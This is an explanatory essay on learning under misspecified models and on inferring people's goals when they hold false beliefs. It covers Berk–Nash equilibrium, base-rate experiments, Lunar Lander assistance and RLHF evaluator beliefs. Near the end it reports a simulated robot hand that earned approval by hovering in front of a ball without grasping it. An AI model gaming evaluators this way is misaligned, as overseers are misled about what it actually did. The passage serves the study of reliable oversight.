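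The statistician Berk worked out in 1966 which hypothesis wins when an observer watches without acting. Let Q(y) be the true probability of observation y, and Q_θ(y) its probability under hypothesis θ. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly the hypothesis fits:

$$D(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and a hypothesis is zero only if the hypothesis assigns every observation its true probability. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes with each observation, on average, by the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences, and belief ends up on the hypothesis with the smaller divergence.

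If an experimenter makes the forager open its box after one minute on every visit, the divergence is 0.51 for the hypothesis of 0.9 and 0.34 for the hypothesis of 0.15. A forager that starts with even odds and reasons correctly from accurate data will typically favour the false hypothesis of 0.15 by about 1,000 to 1 after 40 visits.

### When actions shape the evidence

A forager that chooses how long to wait also affects what it learns, because a long wait tests the two hypotheses differently from a short one.

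| Wait (minutes) | True chance of food | Chance if p were 0.9 | Chance if p were 0.15 | Divergence of 0.9 | Divergence of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 15% | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 75% | 99% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 99.9% | 39% | 0.49 | 0.52 |

After waits of one or two minutes, 0.15 fits better, and a forager that believes 0.15 will wait three minutes. But after three-minute waits, 0.9 fits better, and a forager that believes 0.9 will go back to waiting one minute. Each wait produces evidence that favours a different wait, so the forager never settles on one. An observer might mistake the switching for noise, although the forager makes the best choice given its beliefs on every visit.

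Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, credit Nyarko (1991) with a similar result about a monopolist. The monopolist sets a price, sees how much it sells and updates its estimate of a straight-line demand curve, but the true curve is not among those it considers. In Nyarko's case, the monopolist cannot settle on any single price.

When behaviour does come to rest, Esponda and Pouzo call the resting point a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. Let σ(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a. The misfit of hypothesis θ is then

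$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,D\bigl(Q(\cdot\,|\,a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\,|\,a)\bigr),$$

so a hypothesis pays only for its errors about actions that the agent actually takes. In equilibrium, the agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and it believes only hypotheses with the smallest possible K. The actions produce the data that support the beliefs that justify the actions. If the truth is among the hypotheses and the data single it out, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

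Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) shows that only "uniform" equilibria, where the action is optimal under every best-fitting hypothesis and not just one, can be long-run outcomes of learning.

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, adapted from a story by Tversky and Kahneman, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so his comments have no effect. The second performance still tends to be worse after a good first one and better after a bad first one. The instructor doesn't know about this *regression to the mean* and attributes every change to what he said. He also dislikes giving undeserved praise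 or criticism. Suppose doing so lowers his utility by twice the first performance's distance from the average.

At first he criticises everyone below average and praises everyone above it. The students he criticises then improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and those he praises get worse by the same amount. He concludes that criticism works, so he starts to criticise slightly above-average performances too. Now he praises only very good performances, and the student's next performance is even less likely to match those, so praise looks even more harmful. He stops raising his standard when he is criticising 81% of performances. By then he thinks that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.43.

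A careful instructor could find a flaw in this theory. Among the students he criticises, he expects those who did worst the first time to do worst again, but they don't. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) objects more generally that a Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only the best fit available, even if the agent's own observations contradict it. The paper proposes the stricter condition that the agent's beliefs must be consistent with what it observes after every action it takes.

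Another recent proposal, *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025), instead loosens the concept to cover agents whose behaviour never settles down. It defines the largest "self-justified" set of actions, in which each action is optimal under some belief that best fits the data that actions in the set can produce. The paper proves that any action the agent keeps returning to belongs to this set. If the set contains only one action, behaviour converges to it.

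*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which applies the idea to language models, explains how to find the set by elimination. The procedure starts with all the actions, removes those that no best-fitting belief could justify, and repeats with the data that the remaining actions could produce. For the forager that considers only 0.9 and 0.15, the first round removes waits of four, five and six minutes, because no mixture of the two hypotheses makes them optimal. The other three waits remain. A forager that alternates between long and short waits can produce data that fit both hypotheses equally well, and it may then hold any mixture of them. The theory therefore predicts that the forager will eventually stop waiting longer than three minutes, but not how long it will wait on any particular visit.

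### Overconfidence that learning makes worse

The instructor's predictions remain inaccurate, so he has a chance of discovering his mistake. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models an overconfident agent who ends up with predictions that are right on average but a worse choice than the one it started with.

Here is a simple version. A worker's output is

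$$a + b - 0.16\,(e-b)^2,$$

where a is the worker's ability, b is the quality of the project and e is effort. Better projects deserve more effort, and the best effort is equal to b. The true values are a = 1 and b = 5. The worker is certain that a is 2 and starts with the correct estimate of b. Each time, the worker sets e to the current estimate of b, sees the output, and then finds the value of b that would explain it. (Real output would also vary at random, which the table leaves out.)

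| Effort | Output the worker expects | Actual output | New estimate of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 4.12 |
| 4.12 | 6.12 | 5.88 | 3.89 |
| 3.89 | 5.89 | 5.80 | 3.80 |
| 3.75 (at rest) | 5.75 | 5.75 | 3.75 |

The first output is disappointing. The worker can't attribute this to a lack of ability, so it concludes that the project is poor. It then puts in less effort, which lowers output further and seems to confirm that conclusion. Being free to act on what it learns leaves the worker worse off. If someone had kept effort at 5, its estimate of the project would have stopped at 4.12 and output would have stayed at 6.

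Heidhues and colleagues prove that once beliefs have converged, the differences between actual and predicted output have exactly the distribution the agent expects of random noise, so even unlimited data would give no sign of the error. A return to effort 5 would reveal it, because the worker would expect an output of 5.5 and get 6, but the worker has little reason to try this while their predictions keep coming true.

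A larger penalty for mistakes makes this mistake worse. If the 0.16 in the formula rises to 0.24, the worker settles at an effort of 3.33 and an output of 5.33. The worker's first misjudgement now causes a larger loss, and a worker who is certain of its ability must attribute the extra loss to an even worse project. A noisy optimiser would instead keep its effort closer to the best level.

Underconfidence does less damage. A worker who is certain that a is 0 at first produces more than expected and raises the estimate of b to 6.25. The worker then puts in too much effort, so output falls to 5.75, below what the worker now expects, and the estimate comes back down. The estimate and output both settle at about 5.88. Heidhues and colleagues show that an underconfident agent never loses more than the amount by which it underrates its ability, whereas an overconfident agent's loss can be many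 times its overconfidence.

The overconfident worker may also give up a good project too early. Suppose another job would pay 5.9. The worker at first expects 7 from the project and stays, but leaves once that expectation falls below 5.9, even though an effort of 5 would have produced 6. Economists usually expect overconfident people to persist too long, so this prediction is unusual. Heidhues and colleagues had found no direct evidence for it.

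Overconfidence can also be harmless. If output depends on a and b only through their sum, the worker's two errors cancel. A worker who is certain that a is 2 will conclude that b is 4, get the correct total of 6, and choose the right effort. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run choice is optimal for every combination of true and believed values only if the problem has essentially this form, in which the data could never separate a from b.

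The quadratic formula has an unstable resting point at 0 as well as the one at 3.75, and a worker whose estimate started below 0 would keep lowering it forever. Heidhues and colleagues limit how steeply losses can rise, which leaves a single resting point, and show that beliefs converge to it with probability one.

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the mechanism with a laboratory experiment. Biased participants' beliefs became increasingly mistaken, and letting them experiment and gather new information was sometimes counterproductive.

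### Two hundred rounds of feedback

In the overconfidence model, people's own choices distort the evidence they learn from. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, removed this distortion and found that many people still failed to learn. They studied base-rate neglect, using a problem in which 15 out of 100 projects are successes and a test gives the right result for 80% of successes and 80% of failures. The computer drew a project at random, and participants estimated the chance that it was a success if the test was positive and if it was negative.

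Successes that test positive make up 12% of all cases (0.15 × 0.8), and failures that test positive make up 17% (0.85 × 0.2). The probability of success after a positive test is therefore 12/29, or 41%. After a negative test it is 4%. People who ignore the base rate answer 80% and 20%.

The 128 students answered the same problem for 200 rounds. After each round they saw the test result and whether the project was a success, and a list on the screen showed all earlier outcomes. Their answers did not affect what they saw. Half of the students knew the two figures, 15% and 80%, while the other half had to learn from outcomes alone.

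In the first round, 56% of the informed students gave exactly the answers one gets by ignoring the base rate, and fewer than 5% gave the correct ones. Over the 200 rounds, their average estimate of the chance of success after a positive test fell from 64% to 54%. The uninformed students' average fell from 60% to 46%, which was closer to the correct answer, even though only the informed students had all the information needed to work it out.

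Random error can't easily explain the difference between the groups, since both had the same task and the same kind of feedback. The difference also disappeared when Esponda and colleagues excluded the informed students who had ignored the base rate at the start. The problem was a particular misunderstanding that the two figures had prompted.

Esponda and colleagues then ran further versions of the experiment to find out why the misunderstanding lasted.

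| Version | Average answer after a positive test, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Informed | 54% |
| Uninformed | 46% |
| Informed, and told after round 1 if their answers were wrong | 43% |
| Informed, with a running table of frequencies | 44% |
| Uninformed, with a running table of frequencies | 41% |
| Correct answer | 41% |

Telling informed students just once that their first answers were wrong was enough to make them learn from the feedback. Even those who had completely ignored the base rate reached an average of 45%. They had been able to learn before the message, but their confidence had kept them from doing so.

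Confidence also made people less interested in the evidence. In another version, students could at any point lock in their answers for all the remaining rounds, but doing so didn't let them leave early. Half of the informed students chose to see more than 20 rounds of feedback, and 4% chose to see all 200. Among the uninformed, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw them all.

To separate confidence from inattention, Esponda and colleagues treat a person's first answer p₀ as though it rested on η imaginary observations. If the person takes in m real observations, in which successes have frequency f, the new answer is

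$$\frac{\eta\,p_0 + m f}{\eta + m}.$$

Esponda and colleagues estimated η from the versions with the running table, assuming that people there took in everything. For the answer after a positive test, η was 4.2 for informed students and 2.2 for uninformed ones. On average a student saw 59 positive tests, which should have far outweighed a prior worth 4.2 observations. By this formula, a fall from 64% to 54% means that informed students took in only about three of the 59, while uninformed students took in about six. Their fuller analysis attributes the gap between the groups about equally to confidence and inattention.

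Individual students varied widely around these averages. In the last round, 34% of informed students still gave answers within ten percentage points of those that ignore the base rate, while 36% gave answers within ten points of the frequencies they had seen.

The experiment is good evidence that a false belief can survive a lot of feedback, but it doesn't fit the theory of misspecified learning exactly. In that theory, agents use all their data and stay wrong because the truth is not among their hypotheses. Most of these students, however, could accept the truth once they had a reason to look for it. They were more like the diner who never goes back to the restaurant, except that the evidence was on the screen in front of them. Limited computation also contributed to the error, since a table that did the counting for them removed most of it.

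Esponda and colleagues conclude that errors are most likely to last when people have a simple but wrong picture of the problem, because they don't suspect that it is wrong. People who find a problem difficult know that they may be wrong and pay more attention. A second set of experiments, on a voting problem that people tend to misread as a choice about risk, supports this. With a clear description, people who had the relevant figures again did worse in the long run than people without them. When the researchers made the description more complicated, people were less confident and the two groups did equally well.

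Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. Esponda and colleagues cite a study of Indonesian seaweed farmers by Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein. The farmers had substantial evidence that pod size mattered, but they kept using the wrong size because they never examined their data in a way that would have shown this.

People who correct an error in one problem may still make it in another. At the end of the base-rate experiment, everyone received new figures for the base rate and the accuracy of the test. Students who had been informed from the start did better than the others on this problem, but still showed some neglect of the base rate. *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023) reports a related experiment on a simpler principle, that belief should rise after a positive signal and fall after a negative one. Most people violated it at first and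 learned to follow it from feedback. When the numbers changed, only half of those who had learned it still followed it.

### Which mistakes should die out

Competition might remove people who hold wrong models, even if no individual corrects their own. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies a population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better actions become more common. The overconfident worker's error should disappear under these conditions, because a worker who knows that a is 1 can settle at an effort of 5 and earn 6 instead of 5.75.

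But selection favours good actions, and a more accurate model doesn't always lead to a better action. Suppose that all foragers are certain that p is 0.4. They wait three minutes, which is the best wait, and find food 87.5% of the time when they expect to find it 78.4% of the time. A mutant that is certain p is 0.6 would expect 93.6% from the same wait, which fits the data slightly better. Yet the mutant waits only two minutes and earns 5.50 instead of 5.75, so its model doesn't spread. Fudenberg and Lanzani show that a population can resist better-fitting models for this reason. Selection also doesn't remove an error that does the animal no harm where it lives.

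When an agent's reward depends only on its own choices, it cannot earn more with a wrong model than with an accurate one. This doesn't hold in games, because other players respond to what the agent does. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, ask when a group with a wrong model can invade a population with an accurate one. One of their applications is a market with two firms that misjudge how strongly demand responds to price.

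Suppose that two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both understand this, each produces 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one firm believes that each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5, and works out the rest of the demand curve from the prices it sees. Because it underestimates how much its output lowers the price, it produces 6 units. Its rival sees this and cuts back to 3. The price is then 3, exactly as the mistaken firm predicts, and that firm earns 18 while its accurate rival earns 9. A mistaken newcomer among accurate firms therefore does better than they do.

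The mistaken firm keeps this advantage only if it keeps learning. In a market where the price is 24 minus total output, two accurate firms would earn 64 each. A firm that is wrong about the 0.5 but refits the rest of its demand curve would produce 12 units and earn 72. A firm that kept its whole demand curve from the smaller market would produce only 2 units and earn 22. He and Libgober prove that in some environments, an accurate population is vulnerable to wrong models that leave room for learning but not to fixed false beliefs.

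The error about the 0.5 helps a newcomer but lowers profits across the industry if every firm shares it. In the smaller market, each firm would then produce 4.8 units and earn about 11.5, compared with 16 when all were accurate. Accuracy would not spread, because an accurate firm that entered this market would earn only about 10.2. He and Libgober also find cases in which players with a wrong model do badly when they are rare but well when they are common, because they learn different things from playing one another than from playing accurate opponents.

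## Which assumption better reveals what people want

Experience often fails to correct false beliefs, so a system that learns people's goals by watching them will sometimes watch people who stay wrong about the world. The system has to assume something about their errors before it can infer their goals, and a false assumption can lead it to pursue a goal that nobody has.

The one-box forager shows how each assumption can lead to mistakes. Suppose a robot is about to take over opening the box. It knows that food arrives with probability 0.5 per minute, but not whether each minute of waiting reduces the forager's reward by 1 or 3. It has watched the forager open the box after one minute on ten visits in a row.

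Suppose the robot assumes that the forager knows the odds and follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. That forager would open the box after one minute on 58% of visits if a minute cost it 3, but on only 6% if a minute cost it 1. After seeing the forager open the box after one minute on all ten visits, the robot favours the higher cost by about 16 billion to 1, so it opens the box after one minute too. If the robot instead assumes that the forager believes p is 0.9 and never errs in choosing, it learns nothing about the cost from the visits, because such a forager would open the box after one minute at either cost. The robot keeps its initial guess, say 1, and waits three minutes.

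| The forager | Its reward if the robot assumes noise | Its reward if the robot assumes a false belief | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes p = 0.9, and a minute costs it 1 | 4.00 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Knows p = 0.5, and a minute costs it 3 | 2.00 | −0.25 | 2.00 |

Either assumption does harm when it is false, but assuming noise leaves the robot almost certain about the cost even when it is wrong. If the robot instead assumes that the person has a false belief, it remains unsure about the cost and has a reason to ask.

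### Why bias is worse than noise

Random errors matter less with more data. Suppose a woman values a concert ticket at £40 and her bids vary around that figure with a standard deviation of £8. An observer who averages 64 of her bids will typically be off by about £1.

Suppose that she now sees a random number between 0 and 100 before each bid, and that it influences her, as in the anchoring experiments. She bids 80% of £40 plus a fifth of the number, with the same noise as before. Her average bid is £42, and averaging more bids won't bring it down to £40. An observer who records the numbers will notice that her bids tend to rise with them. After 50 bids, the evidence against a theory with only noise will typically be tens of thousands to 1.

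But the observer can repair the theory by supposing either that the ticket is always worth £40 to her and the number biases her bids, or that she really does value it at £32 plus a fifth of the number. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and neither more bids nor a preference for simple theories will show which explanation is right. Pure noise is easier to handle because a single number describes it, however many bids there are. Some of people's goals really are complicated, such as their tastes in food and music, so assuming simple goals and blaming every complication on bias would sometimes be wrong.

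### Learning what a person believes about the controls

An observer can learn what people believe by watching them in tasks where it already knows what they want. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used such tasks to infer people's beliefs about a system's *dynamics*, meaning what each action does in each state. They then used these beliefs to infer what people were trying to do in other tasks.

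A program normally learns dynamics from records of states, actions and the states that followed. Here that would recover only the real dynamics, because no record contains the state that the person expected. Reddy and colleagues get at it through the person's choices. They assume that the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, using values that follow from the dynamics T that the person believes in:

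$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr], \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

This is the Bellman equation with a "soft" maximum, which gives the method its name, *inverse soft Q-learning*. The person in this account optimises under a wrong model and also chooses noisily.

Each task i has its own known rewards and so its own values Q_i, but the person brings the same T to all of them. The program searches for T and all the Q_i together by minimising

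$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \ln \pi_i(a|s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2.$$

The first part is small when the values make the person's recorded actions probable. In the second part, δ_i is the difference between the two sides of the equation for Q in task i, and the constant ρ sets how heavily the program penalises that difference. The penalty keeps the program from simply choosing the values that best fit the actions, because all the values must follow from one set of believed dynamics. When there are too many states to check, the program applies the penalty to a random sample of them.

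Observing one task is not enough to infer what a person believes the keys do. If the only task is to reach the top left corner of a grid, an observer can explain any key press by supposing that the person thinks the key takes them straight there. If the person presses the same key in the same square when the target is the bottom right corner, that explanation fails, because the key can't lead straight to both corners. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs, so that a person may expect one key to do what another really does, but may not expect a key to do something that no key can do.

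The first tests of the method used simulated people, and later ones used real people. Some simulated people moved around a grid of 49 squares using scrambled keys, and the method learned their beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew. Another pushed an object around a plane as though it had no inertia, so it swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. From these failures, the method correctly inferred that the simulated person believed the keys set the object's velocity, when they set its acceleration.

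In the simulations, a standard reward inference method that assumed that the person knew the real dynamics could not learn the rewards of people with scrambled keys. It succeeded once it used the dynamics the program had inferred. A method that inferred rewards and dynamics at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the dynamics first.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

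The test with human players used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, each of which counted as a separate task. Twelve people with an average age of 24 practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Some played the assisted rounds first, and others played the unassisted rounds first.

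Seven numbers control the physics of the game, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of these numbers and looked for the mixture of settings that made people's play look most sensible. Game speed mattered far more than the other six numbers. People played as though the game ran slower than it did, which in this game also means weaker forces. In the real game, they often fell to the ground before they could stop the craft.

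At every step, the assistance program calculated where the player expected their action to take the craft, then carried out the action that would bring it closest to there under the real dynamics. This did not require knowing where the player wanted to land. The program's model of each player's beliefs came from the unassisted play of earlier participants, and the researchers later checked that the player's own unassisted rounds led to the same model.

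With assistance, people landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often. Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. People rated the statement "My intended actions were carried out" at 5.25 on a seven-point scale with assistance, compared with 2.75 without it. With assistance, they also made 84 control actions a minute rather than 18, and the craft moved 30% more slowly on average.

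This is good evidence that the translation helps, but weaker evidence that people believed the game was slow. The study had only twelve participants, and nobody can observe their beliefs directly. Someone who knows the true speed but reacts too slowly to keep up might play the same way as someone who underestimates it. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less computation. They compared the assistance only with no assistance, so they can't rule out that a program that simply slowed the craft down would have helped too.

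The model of belief was also very small, with at most seven parameters in any task with continuous movement. Reddy and colleagues say that a model with more parameters would require better ways of ruling out implausible beliefs. Modelling false beliefs about a crowded street or another person's motives would take many more parameters.

### When the observer assumes the wrong error

Later studies used simulated people to measure how much a false assumption about human error harms inferences about what people want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan gave an observer 64 possible sets of rewards and let it watch up to 30 actions by a person with a known flaw. The flaws included false beliefs, such as optimism, and other failings, such as short-sighted planning. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, it could end up assigning the true rewards a lower probability than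 if it had ignored the evidence.

In one example, a person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a small reward because a larger one is out of range. An observer who assumes the person's choices are noisy concludes that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the noise assumption because the observer's β was fixed at 10. The observer therefore expected few serious mistakes and inferred too much from the ones it saw.

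Observers who knew the type of flaw but misjudged its strength often did much better than those who assumed the person's errors were noise. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noise. An observer may therefore not need an exact model of a person's errors, but it does need a rough one. Errors may also come from habits, which the Boltzmann policy distribution captures, or from poor memory.

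Chan and colleagues also found that a flaw can make it easier to infer what people want if the observer models the flaw correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much they liked speed, so the observer typically gave the true rewards a probability of 25%, the same as a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they liked speed enough, and the typical probability rose to 50%. An accurate model of the flaw is hard to get for real drivers, though easy for simulated ones.

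If nobody knows which flaw people have, a program might learn it from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to train a neural network to imitate how a simulated person turns rewards into actions. They then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. They scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred goals. The table gives some of the scores as percentages of the maximum.

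| Simulated person | Network trained on perfect choice | Network trained on noisy choice | Network trained on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87 | 74 | 87 |
| Overconfident about where actions lead | 88 | 71 | 82 |
| Noisy | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7 | 84 | 79 |
| Noisy and easily tempted by nearby rewards | 53 | 77 | 99 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67 | 80 | 90 |

Learning the flaw was best on average, but not for overconfident people, the one group in this table with a false belief. Shah and colleagues also found that using the network lowered scores. When they replaced it with an exact planning formula that assumed people were nearly perfect, the score for overconfident people without noise rose to 97.5%. The false belief did little harm here because these people still tended to reach the best square, and knowing that square is enough to score well. Where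 a false belief leads people to the wrong place, as in Lunar Lander, an observer can't rely on where they end up to learn what they want.

The program could also work without known rewards if the network started as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted to the person. This version scored about 86% on average. Without that starting point it scored about 3%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

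### Noise as a safe default

The table also supports assuming noise when one knows nothing else. Assuming noise in a perfect person lowered the score from 87% to 74%, while assuming perfection in a noisy person lowered it from 91% to 9%. Assuming noise never scored below 71% for any of the twelve types.

How safe the assumption is depends on β. Many researchers set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recommend measuring it instead. They tell a person which rewards to pursue, watch what the person does, and choose the β that makes those actions most probable. In their simulations, this worked almost as well as knowing the true β, and setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low.

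Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses. If a mistake loses 2 units of reward under the true rewards, its probability is at most 14% at β = 1 but at most 0.005% at β = 5. An observer who assumes too high a β will therefore reject the true rewards after seeing a single such mistake.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β does no harm when the person chooses perfectly, because the true rewards still fit the choices best. But their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which also depends on the rewards. The forager that loses 3 per minute always opens its box after one minute. An observer with β = 1 expects its choices to vary more, and explains their consistency by inferring a larger loss per minute. After ten visits, the observer favours a loss of 6 over the true loss of 3 by about 170 to 1. If the food were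 then worth 40, a robot that acted on this estimate would wait two minutes instead of three, and the forager would end up 2 worse off.

A measured β helped with some systematic errors, including short-sightedness, although an observer who knew the actual bias often did much better. It did not help with optimism, in which people overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied from one set of rewards to another, so a value measured in one task did not apply to another. For extreme optimists, no combination of β and rewards fitted the behaviour well. Optimism was the only bias tested that consists of a false belief about the world, so this result supports the wrong-model view.

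Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people, who steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Measuring β improved inference from the steering, which was hard to do, but not from the comparisons, which people found easy. Measuring β helped most when the program could choose which kind of evidence to ask for. With β set to 1 for both kinds, the program gave the steering too much weight.

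The mistaken forager shows the limits of this caution. If the robot in the opening example lowers β from 1 to 0.1, its odds in favour of the wrong cost after ten visits are about 80 to 1 instead of 16 billion to 1. But after 50 visits they are back above three billion to 1, so a low β only delays the error. If the robot measures β while it knows that a minute costs the forager 1, it gets zero, as in the earlier example, and treats everything the forager does as random. This is safe, but the robot learns nothing, whereas a robot that allowed for false beliefs could narrow down what the forager believes about p.

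Treating people's errors as random noise is therefore a reasonable default when there are few observations and the robot can ask before it acts. This assumption becomes less safe as data accumulate, because a systematic error looks more and more like a preference. Horter and colleagues' 2026 method, which lowers β for suspicious judgements, avoids this problem only where the program can detect the bias.

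### How accurate the model of people has to be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model lead to only small mistakes about goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small mistakes in the model can lead to large mistakes about goals. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they construct a hypothetical person who differs from the observer's model by as little as one likes, but whose true goals are far from those the observer infers.

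The trick is to change the person's behaviour only at the actions the observer happened to see. Suppose someone turns a dial to 0.7314, which under the observer's model suggests a moderate liking for heat. The real person might have a quirk that appears only if they hate heat and makes them enormously more likely to choose a setting extremely close to 0.7314. The quirk covers such a narrow range that it barely changes their overall behaviour, yet it makes 0.7314 strong evidence that they hate heat. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody expects real people to have quirks that match the data so neatly.

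They then prove a more encouraging result under an assumption that excludes such quirks. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a single, sufficiently curved hump as a function of the rewards. Roughly, if a higher reward for something has made an action less likely, a still higher reward must not make it more likely again. With θ* for the true reward parameters, θ̃ for the inferred ones and c for the curvature, the average error satisfies

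$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts under the true rewards. Because the left side is a square, halving the guaranteed limit on the distance between the two sets of rewards requires a fourfold reduction in D.

If the person's only fault is a false belief about the dynamics, D is at most 2|A|R_max Δ/(1−γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and Δ is the largest error in the believed probabilities, measured like ε_T in the simulation lemma. The horizon is squared again, which makes the bound very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a horizon of ten steps and 1% of the probability misplaced, the bound is 16. By comparison, a model that gave only a 1% chance to something a person does every time would have a D of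 4.6.

In one experiment, a more accurate model of people did give a better estimate of what they wanted. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them and tried to infer where the landing pad was. Like Reddy and colleagues' players, these people failed to allow for gravity. As the researchers mixed more of the people's real behaviour into a model of near-perfect play, the estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. However, someone improving a model of people in practice has no correct model to mix in, so they may correct one bias and leave another that used to cancel it out.

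In a later talk called *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan said the assumption behind the encouraging result is probably not true of people, "but almost". She also called the noisy model of people "completely wrong", though sometimes useful, and thought better models would probably lead to better inferences about what people want.

### False beliefs of people who judge AI systems

Most of these studies concern people who act for themselves. Developers of language models also learn goals from people who judge what an AI system has done, and those people can be wrong about what it did. In an early example, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

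Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting approval to what the evaluator believes happened. They describe behaviour by a list of features, each of which has a fixed value to the evaluator. If ε(ω) is the degree to which she believes that feature ω is present, and R(ω) is its value to her, her feedback is

$$\sum_\omega \varepsilon(\omega)\,R(\omega).$$

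The real worth of the behaviour is found by replacing ε in the same sum with the true degree of each feature. An observer who knows what she believed about each video can solve for her values and then apply them to what really happened.

Suppose a rater gives 8 points to a video in which she thinks the hand grasped the ball gently, and 5 to one in which she thinks it grasped the ball roughly. A grasp is then worth 5 points to her and gentleness 3. If the hand in the first video only hovered gently in front of the ball, its behaviour was worth only 3 points to her, but a system that took her feedback at face value would score it 8.

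If every grasp she thought she saw had also looked gentle, the observer would know only that grasping and gentleness together were worth 8. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when her beliefs about the videos vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur. (In linear algebra terms, the believed combinations must span the possible ones.) They also show that the observer does not need her exact list of features, as long as its own list can express everything hers can. They suggest looking for such a list inside large AI models. The paper is purely theoretical, and it assumes that someone can find out what evaluators believe, which is the hard part in practice.

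Evaluators may also have false beliefs about what the AI system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the short road is worth 10, the long road 6 and a fall −100. Someone who thinks the car has a 1% chance of falling values the short road at 8.9 and prefers it, while someone who thinks the chance is 10% values it at −1 and prefers the long road. A system that assumes people compare only what the videos show would conclude that the second person likes long journeys.

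Dandekar and colleagues tested how much such beliefs matter by training a simulated agent on simulated preferences. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs and made random moves at a fixed rate. The person judging it assumed a rate for these moves, which could be wrong. The table gives the agent's average return.

| Rate that the judge assumes | Real rate 0 | Real rate 0.1 | Real rate 0.3 | Real rate 0.5 |
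|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

An accurate judge produced the best agent at three of the four real rates. In this table, expecting too little of an agent did more harm than expecting too much, though Dandekar and colleagues emphasise the danger of expecting too much. A perfect agent lost at least 4.4 when its judge thought it moved at random, while the clumsiest agent lost only 1.1 when its judge thought it was perfect.

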